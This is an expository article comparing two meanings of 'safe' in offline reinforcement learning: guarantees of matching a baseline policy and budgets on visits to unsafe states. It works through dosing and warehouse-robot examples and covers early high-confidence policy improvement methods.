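# Safety Definitions in Offline Reinforcement Learning: Baseline-Performance Guarantees and Limits on Unsafe States

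## Learning from recorded data, and the two meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm learns which action to take in each situation to maximize the total reward. Usually it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, which many papers call batch reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead computes a new way of acting solely from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists education, healthcare, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where this is attractive because experiments are expensive or dangerous.

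Nobody has tried the new policy before it goes into use, so researchers want some assurance in advance that it is "safe". This can mean either that the new policy will very probably perform at least about as well as the previous one, or that it keeps the average number of visits to unsafe states under a limit. Simão's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treats these as two separate problems.

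### States, actions and returns

Both meanings use the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process. For example, a hospital might want to learn from its records how to dose a blood thinner. The *state* is what a patient's chart shows that day: the latest clotting test, weight, and other drugs. The *action* is the dose. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that tomorrow's chart will be s′ if today's chart is s and the patient receives dose a. The *reward* is a score for each day, say 1 if the clotting test is in the target range and 0 otherwise. The daily rewards are added up, with a reward t days ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten days from now adds about 0.60 to the total.

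A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The discounted sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Patients respond differently to the same dose, so one policy produces many different returns, and researchers judge it by the average. This expected return is the policy's performance:

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hospital charts rarely satisfy it. For example, a doctor may have chosen a low dose because the patient looked frail, but never recorded that reason. Prudencio and colleagues observe that most work on offline learning makes the assumption anyway and treats the recorded information as the full state. Any guarantee proved for a Markov decision process also depends on this assumption.

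### Why a fixed dataset misleads

Each record is a transition, which consists of a state, the action someone took, the reward, and the next state. The policy that chose those actions is the behaviour policy. In a hospital, it is a mixture of many doctors' habits and isn't written down. The baseline policy is the one whose performance the new policy must at least match. The two are usually the same, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the terms interchangeably. But they can differ if, for example, a hospital requires the new policy to perform at least as well as its written protocol, and the records come from doctors who often departed from that protocol.

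There is good reason to hope that a learner can do better than the doctors. One doctor may handle the first days of treatment well and another the last days, and a learner can combine the two approaches even if no recorded patient received both. According to Prudencio and colleagues, the difficulty is telling good behaviour from lucky behaviour.

The most direct way to learn from the records is to count. For each state s and action a, the algorithm estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the share of recorded cases in which s′ came next, and the reward as the average recorded reward. It then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact. This works well when the records contain thousands of cases of every state-action pair.

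Suppose that the standard dose keeps a certain kind of patient in range 70% of the time. The records contain hundreds of uses of this dose, so its estimated success rate is close to 0.7. An unusual dose that works half the time appears in the records only three times. There is a 1/8 chance that all three patients did well, which would make its estimate 1.0. If there are twenty kinds of patient, each with one such rarely tried dose, the chance that the algorithm switches at least one kind to the worse dose is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93%. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favors those that are too high by chance.

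The error then spreads, because an algorithm values a state partly by the states that can follow it, so one inflated estimate makes every path towards it look better too. An online learner would give the unusual dose, see it fail half the time and lower the estimate. Prudencio and colleagues explain that ordinary reinforcement-learning methods often fail on fixed data because their designers counted on such further interaction to correct mistakes. Some online algorithms deliberately overrate unfamiliar actions in order to explore. Simão points out that offline, the same optimism would steer a policy into the parts of the environment that the data cover least.

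More data help only if they cover the right state–action pairs. Simão cites a result of Petrik and colleagues (2016) that bounds how far the policy produced by simple counting can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of times the *rarest* state–action pair occurs in the records, so halving the bound takes four times as many cases of that pair. Laroche and colleagues report that even in small test problems this count is almost always zero, which makes the bound worthless.

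Scarce data can hide harm, just as it can exaggerate benefit. If a dose causes bleeding in 5% of patients and only ten patients received it, there is about a 60% chance that the records show no bleeding, in which case a naive estimate of the risk is zero.

One might hope to catch a bad policy before deployment by estimating its performance from the same records. This is off-policy evaluation: judging one policy with data that another produced. A classical tool for it is importance sampling, which gives each recorded episode a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight is

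$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π_b is the behaviour policy. Nobody needs to know how patients respond to the drug in order to compute it. The average of weight times return is right in expectation, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take. But the weights vary enormously. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each of the ten doses that one patient received, that patient's weight is 2^10 = 1,024, and a single lucky recovery can decide the whole estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a finding that the data needed for safe improvement by this route grow exponentially with the length of the episode. So off-policy evaluation can overrate a policy as well, and it cannot simply stand in for the missing trial run.

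### No worse than the baseline

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a response to this uncertainty. It asks for a policy π that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with π_b now in the role of the baseline. The number ζ is the shortfall in performance that the hospital is prepared to accept, and δ is the chance it is prepared to take that the guarantee fails. Leave discounting aside for a moment and suppose that the doctors keep patients in range on 20 days out of 30. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a policy that manages 19 days is acceptable, and the method may deliver something worse than that in one case out of twenty.

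Papers differ on what counts as a "case". In a theorem from *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022), the environment is fixed and the data are random. If the records were collected afresh many times and the algorithm run on each set, at most a fraction δ of the resulting policies would fall short. Laroche and colleagues instead fix the data and define the probability over the environments that could have produced them. Under both definitions, performance is already averaged over patients before δ enters the formula, so δ is not the chance that a given patient does badly.

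The definition grew out of the statistics of policy evaluation. Given a confidence interval around an off-policy estimate of a new policy's performance, the natural next step is to release the policy only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the baseline. Simão credits the SPI criterion to Thomas and colleagues (2015). Laroche and colleagues place earlier work by Paduraru (2013) and by Mandel and colleagues (2014) in the same family. They base their own formula on the "percentile criterion" of Delage and Mannor (2010), which requires performance to reach a given level with high probability.

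### A limit on unsafe states

The other meaning of "safe" takes a further signal next to the reward, the cost. Someone first decides which states are unsafe, for instance every day on which the clotting test is in the range where bleeding is likely. The cost c(s) is 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else, so its sum over an episode counts the unsafe days. A policy is safe if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \le \kappa$$

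where κ is the cost budget. A budget of 0.1 allows one unsafe day for every ten patients, on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the limit in nearly this form, except that they discount later visits. The more general version lets the cost take any value between 0 and 1, so that some events can count as worse than others.

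Measuring danger as a separate cost, rather than as a penalty in the reward, lets the designer state the tolerable level of danger and leave the trade-off to the algorithm. With a penalty, somebody would have to decide before training how much accident risk to accept for each minute saved. Simão's example is a self-driving car with a reward for short journeys. The car speeds if the penalty is too small, and drives too slowly to deliver its passenger on time if the penalty is too large.

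A decision problem with a budget of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 work. The classical solution assumes that the transition probabilities are known and uses linear programming. The variables are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the budget is one more linear inequality.

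The best policy under a cost budget may choose actions at random, which can look odd. Simão gives an example in which the agent reaches a certain state with probability p, and one action there brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If p is larger than the budget κ, the best policy takes that action with probability κ/p. With p = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, it takes the action one time in five when it reaches the state, so its expected cost is exactly 0.1.

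In the offline setting, the hospital has only the records, not the transition probabilities. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the offline problem in what is now the usual way: from data collected under some behaviour policy, find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the budget κ. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also caps how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. The cap keeps the policy near situations that the records cover, where the estimates of reward and cost can be trusted to some extent, but it does not guarantee that the policy will do as well as the doctors. A policy that meets the budget according to these estimates may still exceed it on the ward.

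### How the surveys divide the field

Both meanings already appear in the definition of safe reinforcement learning in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which covers problems where it matters "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". The survey splits methods into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change how it explores. An offline learner does not explore, so the first branch is the relevant one here, and it has four groups. Worst-case methods maximise the return under the worst outcome or the worst plausible model, risk-sensitive methods subtract a penalty for risk from the return, and constrained methods impose limits. The fourth group contains the rest, mostly measures from finance.

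García and Fernández sort methods by mathematical form, which does not separate performance guarantees from limits on danger, so neither definition has a group to itself. Their constrained methods include a lower bound on the expected return that must hold with high probability, citing Delage and Mannor. Setting this bound to the baseline's performance minus ζ gives the SPI criterion. Altman's constrained processes are in the same group. The cost that equals 1 in an error state and 0 elsewhere appears under the risk-sensitive methods, in work by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), who subtract a multiple of it from the return instead of capping it. In their setting the episode ends at the first error, so without discounting the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

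Later authors have tended to classify meanings of safety by the source of the uncertainty. Laroche and colleagues and Scholl and colleagues both call safety an "overloaded" term. Laroche and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the environment's parameters, where they place the baseline guarantees, from uncertainty internal to the environment, where they place Altman's work. They also list two largely unrelated senses, which concern whether people can interrupt the system and how it explores in a hazardous environment. Simão makes the same main distinction, using the terms epistemic (ignorance, which more data can reduce) and aleatoric (chance, which no amount of data removes).

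It is more useful to separate the two meanings by whether more data would remove the problem. With unlimited data on every state and action, matching the baseline would be trivial, but a cost budget would still rule out some policies. This division is not clean offline, because the cost must also be estimated, and limited data can lead to a policy that exceeds its budget as easily as one that falls below the baseline. Simão's thesis avoids this complication by studying safe policy improvement (SPI) on recorded data and cost constraints in online learning.

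The more specialised surveys each cover either safety constraints or offline learning. Wachi and colleagues consider only constraints and find seven common formulations, ranging from a limit on expected total cost, through a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, to a requirement that every step stay under a threshold with probability one. None of the seven includes a baseline. Prudencio and colleagues classify offline methods by how they work, for example by whether they hold the policy close to the data or penalise actions whose consequences are uncertain. Neither sense of safety is one of their categories. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the two topics, with one chapter on safety constraints and another on the limits of offline data. Its list of open mathematical problems includes the case where both difficulties arise, when a policy trained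 on recorded data has to keep improving in the real environment without unsafe exploration.

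## What each definition permits and forbids

Suppose a warehouse robot makes one delivery trip per episode and can take either of two routes, Slow or Fast. Slow goes around the packing area, has a return of 5, and never brings the robot into an unsafe state, defined here as being within half a metre of a person. Fast goes through the packing area and has a return of 10, but averages 0.2 visits to unsafe states per trip. The robot's current policy, the baseline, takes each route half the time, so its expected return is 7.5 and its expected number of unsafe visits is 0.1 per trip. The warehouse has set a limit of 0.05 expected unsafe visits per trip.

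Assume for now that we know these numbers exactly, so that δ plays no part, and that the warehouse accepts no loss of performance (ζ = 0). Neither definition implies the other. A robot that always takes Fast easily passes the baseline test but makes four times as many unsafe visits as the budget allows. A robot that always takes Slow makes no unsafe visits but fails the baseline test, because it earns only 5 against the baseline's 7.5.

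A robot that takes Fast with probability p has an expected return of 5 + 5p and an expected 0.2p unsafe visits. The baseline test requires p to be at least 1/2 and the budget requires it to be at most 1/4, so no policy passes both. The best policy within the budget takes Fast on one trip in four and earns 6.25. A policy could qualify only if the warehouse accepted a shortfall of ζ = 1.25 or doubled its budget. With only these two routes and no allowed shortfall, the baseline guarantee rules out every policy that makes fewer unsafe visits than the current one.

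A third route removes the conflict. Detour earns 8, with 0.02 unsafe visits per trip.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected unsafe visits | At least as good as the baseline? | Within the budget of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Slow | 5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Fast on one trip in four, otherwise Slow | 6.25 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Baseline (half Slow, half Fast) | 7.5 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Always Fast | 10 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
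| Always Detour | 8 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions still lead to different choices. A learner that maximises return under the baseline test alone will still pick Fast. Under the budget alone, it will take Detour on five trips out of six and Fast on the sixth, which earns 8.33 and uses the whole budget.

The baseline never takes Detour, so if it produced all the offline data, the data contain no Detour trips. The learner can estimate Detour's return and danger only if another policy supplied some of the data, or if Detour consists of stretches that the recorded trips cover, such as the first half of Slow and the second half of Fast. Otherwise, neither definition helps the learner assess the route.

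### Can a penalty replace the budget?

One might reply that the reward was simply incomplete. If unsafe visits matter, the warehouse can subtract a penalty λ from the return for each of them, and a guarantee about performance will then cover danger too. With the penalty, always-Fast is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the baseline is worth 7.5 − 0.1λ, so

$$10 - 0.2\lambda < 7.5 - 0.1\lambda \iff \lambda > 25$$

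This reply is partly right. With a penalty of 50, always-Fast is worth 0 and the baseline 2.5, so always-Fast fails the test. But with a penalty of 20, always-Fast is worth 6 and the baseline 5.5, so always-Fast passes despite making twice as many unsafe visits. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general weakness of baseline guarantees on a weighted sum, since a large enough gain in one objective can outweigh a loss in another. It instead requires the new policy to match the baseline on every objective separately. In the warehouse, that would rule out always-Fast whatever the penalty, but it would still allow the baseline's rate of 0.1 unsafe visits per trip.

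The more basic problem is that the baseline always passes a comparison with itself. It passes whether the penalty is 50 or 5,000, even though it makes 0.1 unsafe visits per trip, which is twice the budget. If the guarantee allows a shortfall, a robot can be less safe than the baseline and still pass. With λ = 50 and ζ = 1, a robot that takes Fast on 70% of its trips passes while making 0.14 unsafe visits per trip. A relative guarantee therefore sets no absolute limit on unsafe visits, even when the reward penalises them.

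Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) make the same criticism of safe policy improvement (SPI) in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They say that SPI assumes a safe baseline and guarantees only approximate improvement on it, with no bound on how safe the resulting policy is. The warehouse example shows that even a safe baseline doesn't ensure a safe result. If the present policy were always-Slow, which makes no unsafe visits, always-Fast would still pass the unpenalised test because its return is 10 and always-Slow's is 5.

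With a penalty, a learner doesn't have to keep the baseline policy. Once λ exceeds 25, always-Slow has the highest penalised return of all the mixtures of Slow and Fast, and it meets the budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) contains a similar theorem for a method that adds the cost so far to the state and penalises trajectories that violate the constraint. If the penalty is above a certain bound, every optimal policy of the modified problem satisfies the original budget. But a learner with few records may not find an optimal policy. A baseline guarantee applies to whatever policy the learner returns, which may be the baseline itself if the method falls back on it where data are scarce.

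Even the optimal policy under a penalty can be a poor solution to the original problem. If Slow and Fast are the only options, the optimal policy always chooses Fast when λ is below 25 and always chooses Slow when λ is above 25. At λ = 25, every mixture of the two has a penalized value of 5. The policy the warehouse should use, Fast on one trip in four, is therefore never the unique optimum.

The same problem occurs outside the warehouse. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three places ensures that the agent will learn a policy that meets the requirements.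 The paper shows that a common alternative, raising the weight on a requirement during training whenever the agent falls short of it, doesn't generally converge to an optimal policy either. The weights have to keep changing while the agent runs. In the warehouse, the robot would switch between always-Fast and always-Slow as λ moved above and below 25, and only the long-run mixture would meet the budget.

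Outside reinforcement learning the failure can be more severe. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, take the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives one of the two endpoints, whatever the penalty coefficient c. The endpoint π/2 violates the constraint, while 0 satisfies it but makes cos x larger than necessary. In convex problems (roughly, those whose objective and constraint functions never curve downward), the right coefficient recovers the solution, but one still has to know that coefficient.

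Finding the right penalty often takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues replicate an experiment in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a search over penalties took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. The search is harder for an offline learner because it can't run the policy from each trial to count visits to unsafe states, and must estimate them from the same records every time.

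They also object that a penalty makes it hard to see who decided what. Lowering λ from 50 to 20 looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 visibly relaxes a requirement. I think this is their best argument where safety work is concerned, and it doesn't depend on any mathematics.

The case for budgets has limits, however. With Detour available, any penalty between about 11 and 150 makes always-Detour the best policy, so a rough guess at the penalty would be enough. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties may suit soft preferences, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. The second point is particularly important offline, where no other data are available.

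### Ignorance and chance

The discussion so far has assumed exact returns and visit rates. A learner that has only recorded data faces both incomplete knowledge and chance, and the two definitions treat these differently.

Suppose each trip by Fast has a 0.2 probability of one unsafe visit and never has more than one. Chance determines which trips have a visit. A million more records would make the learner's estimate of this probability more accurate but would not change the probability.

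The baseline guarantee deals with uncertainty about the environment, and its δ is the allowed probability that misleading data will cause the guarantee to fail. The budget for unsafe states deals with chance within episodes by limiting an average over episodes, but in its basic form it makes no allowance for misleading data.

Nothing prevents a designer from adding one. If D is the dataset and π_D the policy that the algorithm learns from it, the requirement becomes

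$$\Pr_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \le \kappa\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The expectation inside the brackets is over trips, and the probability outside is over datasets. A warehouse operator who sets κ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 would accept a one-in-twenty chance of getting a policy that averages more than 0.05 visits per trip.

This kind of confidence requires a lot of data, even in the easiest case, where the records contain many trips by the exact route in question. Concluding with 95% confidence that at most 5% of trips have an unsafe visit requires 59 trips without one, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Detour's true rate is 2%, well under the 5% limit, but 59 Detour trips have a 70% chance of including at least one unsafe visit and so failing this test. A test on 181 trips that allows up to four trips with an unsafe visit gives the same confidence, and Detour passes it about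 70% of the time. A policy that differs from the one in the records would generally need even more data, because off-policy evaluation weights the trips unevenly.

Satija and colleagues explain how to derive an absolute limit, with a confidence level, from a baseline guarantee. The limit is the baseline's level plus the estimated change, with an allowance for error in that estimate. Suppose the baseline's 0.1 visits per trip is well established and the learner estimates that switching to Detour would reduce this by 0.08. It can certify that Detour meets the budget of 0.05 only if the error margin is at most 0.03. With a larger margin, the algorithm has to report that it found no solution.

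Many offline methods don't specify a confidence level. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both require only that the true expected cost stay within κ. This defines the goal adequately, but not how confident one must be, from a finite dataset, that the learner has reached it.

Some researchers prefer not to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) trains several models of the environment on the same data, treats their disagreement as a sign of ignorance, and looks for a policy that avoids bad outcomes from either kind of uncertainty. This makes sense if all that matters is how bad an outcome is. The resulting policy is more cautious, but the method does not provide a stated limit that an outsider can check.

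### Four limits on unsafe visits

"Keep unsafe visits under a limit" is itself ambiguous. Let N be the number of unsafe visits in one episode. Wachi and colleagues' survey includes four relevant versions:

- **Expected count:** the average of N is at most κ.
- **Probability of any visit:** the chance that N is at least 1 is at most κ.
- **Zero visits:** N is 0 with probability one.
- **Discounted count:** the average is at most κ after multiplying a visit at step t by γ^t.

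The expected count bounds the probability of any visit. An episode with at least one visit contributes 1 to the probability and at least 1 to the count, so

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N]$$

Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once can't exceed the sum of the chances at each time step, which equals the expected number of unsafe visits. If a warehouse keeps the average at 0.05 unsafe visits per trip, at most 5% of trips include one.

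The bound can be very loose. An average of 0.1 visits per episode may mean one visit in every ten episodes, or a hundred visits in a single episode out of a thousand. In the second case the probability of any visit is 0.001, a hundred times lower than the bound of 0.1. Conversely, a limit on the probability of any visit does not limit the number of visits within an episode. If 10% of episodes contain a hundred visits each, the probability of any visit is still only 0.1, but the expected count is 10.

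The appropriate limit depends on how harm adds up. If a single collision is a disaster, it makes sense to limit the probability of any unsafe visit. If harm grows with each minute in a bad state, it is better to limit the count of time steps spent in unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues use a variant of the probability limit that also covers the task, based on the chance of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. A robot that stays in its charging dock satisfies an ordinary limit on unsafe visits but not this one.

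An average also does not show how bad the worst episodes are. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that averaging lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate this with a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the cost of each of those ten episodes is four times the budget.

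They then measured the effect with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, the algorithms learned online, and in eight of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost was also over the budget, so those policies failed to meet the constraint they were trained on. Only one combination shows the problem in the paper's title. Its mean cost was within the budget at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Its return was 2.9, while the best algorithms reached about 25.

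Lowering the budget for the average cost is one possible remedy. Costs are never negative, so the average over the worst tenth can't be more than ten times the overall average, and a mean cost of 2.5 would guarantee that the worst tenth averages at most 25. Whether a useful policy can achieve this depends on the task. On two simulated locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming brought the worst tenth within the budget without losing return, and training with a lower budget was among the methods that worked. On a navigation task with many hazards, the return collapsed before the worst tenth came near the limit.

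Discounting causes a different problem, because the discounted count of unsafe visits no longer bounds the probability of a visit. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe visit at step 200 counts as 0.99^200, or about 0.13. A robot that makes one unsafe visit in every episode, at step 200, therefore meets a discounted budget of 0.15. For episodes of at most 200 steps, dividing the discounted count by 0.13 restores the bound, but a 5% limit on the probability then requires a discounted budget of about 0.007. The choice of formula matters in practice because algorithms often train on discounted costs while researchers report undiscounted ones, as Tetteh and Fleming note of the implementations they tested.

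When the limit is zero, these distinctions disappear, because the expected count, the discounted count and the probability of any visit can each be zero only if the policy never enters an unsafe state. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) defines the offline problem this way, as finding the policy with the highest return among those whose total cost stays at zero. In the warehouse, only always-Slow qualifies, since Detour's 0.02 visits exceed zero, and the return drops from 8 to 5. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with probability one usually reduce the reward.

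A zero limit is also harder to verify. After 59 trips without an unsafe visit, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and after 299 such trips it could be 1%. No finite number of safe trips can show that the rate is zero. Showing that a policy will never enter an unsafe state therefore requires other evidence, such as knowledge of which transitions are physically possible.

Offline research has mostly limited costs only on average. Of the six offline methods in Wachi and colleagues' table of representative work, five limit the expected total cost and one limits the expected cost at each step.

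### When no policy qualifies

The baseline guarantee always has a solution, because the baseline policy itself satisfies it for any ζ ≥ 0, even with no data. Satija and colleagues make the same observation about their stricter version with several objectives.

Sometimes no policy can meet a budget. If the warehouse closes the Slow route, the lowest achievable rate is Detour's 0.02, so a budget of 0.01 cannot be met. Satija and colleagues regard the need to know suitable limits in advance as the major drawback of constrained Markov decision processes. A baseline comparison avoids this need because the existing policy provides the standard, but the standard is then only as good as that policy. Every route passes if the baseline always takes Slow, but only Fast passes if the baseline always takes Fast.

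With a zero limit, whether a solution exists depends on where the episode starts. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* calls a state infeasible if every policy that starts there eventually violates the constraint. A robot two metres from a person is in a safe state by the warehouse's definition, but if it is moving too fast to stop or turn in time, the state is infeasible. To express this, let h(s) be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere, and define

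$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

A state is infeasible if the highest value of h along the path is positive even under the policy that keeps that value as low as possible. From such a state, any method can at best reduce the violation.

Theorems about constrained learning often exclude such cases by assumption. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' main theorem requires that some policy meet every constraint with room to spare. This assumption is mild for a budget of 0.05, since Detour and Slow both satisfy it. But no policy can satisfy it for a limit of zero, because the number of unsafe visits can't be negative.

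Even if a suitable policy exists, the records may not be sufficient to certify it. A method with a baseline guarantee can then return the baseline, but one that must certify an absolute limit has to return nothing. Returning nothing avoids presenting an uncertified policy as safe, but the warehouse still needs a policy to deliver parcels. In the meantime, it will probably keep running the old one, with its 0.1 visits per trip.

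The table compares the definitions. Each limit on visits to unsafe states also needs a value for δ if the designer wants a confidence level. None of these limits is defined in terms of the baseline's quality, but the estimates depend on which states and actions the recorded data cover.

| Requirement | What someone must specify | What it leaves unprotected | Dependence on the baseline's quality | Does a solution always exist? |
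|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the baseline | Reward, baseline, ζ and δ | Unsafe visits that the reward omits or outweighs; bad individual episodes | Direct: the baseline sets the standard | Yes, the baseline |
| No worse than the baseline, with a penalty per visit | The same, plus the penalty λ | Visits that the baseline already makes; visits that a higher return outweighs | Direct | Yes, the baseline |
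| Limit on the expected count | Unsafe states and κ | Return below the baseline's; many visits in a few episodes | None by definition | No |
| Limit on the probability of any visit | Unsafe states and the highest acceptable probability | Return below the baseline's; further visits after the first | None by definition | No |
| Zero visits | Unsafe states | Return below the baseline's | None by definition | No; impossible from an infeasible starting state |
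| Limit on the discounted count | Unsafe states, κ and γ | Return below the baseline's; visits late in an episode; many visits in a few episodes | None by definition | No |

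## 2015–2016: the first guarantees against doing worse than the baseline

An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies the baseline guarantee but improves nothing, so the difficulty is to return a better policy while keeping the guarantee. Researchers published two ways of doing this in 2015 and 2016. One tests a finished candidate policy on recorded episodes before deployment. The other considers every model of the environment consistent with the data and looks for a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in all of them.

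### Testing a candidate on held-back data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below a threshold ρ₋ is at most δ. The user chooses both numbers. In the warehouse, where the baseline earns 7.5 per trip, the operator could set ρ₋ to 7.5, or to 6.5 to accept a shortfall ζ of 1, or to 9 if a smaller gain wouldn't pay for the installation. Nothing in the method ties the threshold to the baseline. The algorithm works as follows:

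1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Multiply each return in the test set by its importance weight, which measures how much more or less likely the candidate was than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions.
4. From these weighted returns, compute a number that lies below the candidate's true performance with probability at least 1 − δ.
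5. Return the candidate if this lower bound is at least ρ₋, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a search over many policies tends to pick ones that look good by luck, as with the rarely tried doses in the hospital. Testing only one candidate, on fresh data, keeps the chance that a bad policy passes at or below δ.

The search in step 2 picks the policy with the highest estimated performance among those predicted to pass the coming test. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. With few episodes, the search tends to choose a policy that looks excellent on the search set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the search to mixtures of the current policy and a new one. If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the mixture weights both policies equally, the mixture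 takes that action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation on the search set determines the weights.

In the experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's performance, so the guarantee is relative to that estimate rather than its true performance. If the warehouse estimates its baseline at 7.2 when the true value is 7.5, a policy worth 7.3 can pass the test without any statistical error, even though it is worse than the baseline.

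### Why long episodes defeat the test

Importance weights can grow exponentially with episode length. The patient with ten doses had a weight of 1,024, and 20 doses at the same ratio of 2 would give a weight of 2^20 = 1,048,576.

Suppose that the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin flip at every step, and that the candidate always takes the same action in a given state. An episode has weight zero if any recorded action differs from the candidate's choice. On average, only one 20-step episode in 1,048,576 matches at every step. With 100,000 recorded episodes, there is a 91% chance that none matches, in which case the estimate is zero and the candidate fails however good it is. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one episode matches. If its return is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated average is above 10, although the true average cannot exceed 1.

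The lower bound has to allow for these rare, enormous values. Standard bounds do so by subtracting a term proportional to the largest value that *could* occur. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid this by capping every weighted return at a number c. Returns on their scale are never negative, so capping can only lower the average, and a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Let Y be the capped values, Ȳ their mean, σ̂² their sample variance and n their number. With probability at least 1 − δ,

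$$\rho(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The cap c has to be low enough to keep the middle term small without lowering the average too much. The method uses 5% of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

One comparison of the bounds used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The data consisted of 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. A classical bound, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, guaranteed only that performance was above −5,831,000, which is uninformative because performance must lie between 0 and 1. The capped bound guaranteed performance above 0.154.

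Even so, the method needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator of website visitors, fitted to records from a large company, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, a gain of 12%. The method needed 2 million visitor histories to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the level it could guarantee was then only 0.077. With 5 million histories, that level rose to 0.0803. Collecting this much data was feasible for the company, whose site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but no hospital has 2 million comparable courses of treatment.

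### Cheaper bounds with weaker guarantees

Approximate bounds need much less data, and *High Confidence Policy Improvement* offers two. The first uses a t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. This is roughly true for large samples. The second uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded ones, with replacement, and estimates the error from the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use these bounds "semi-safe" because the true failure rate can exceed δ.

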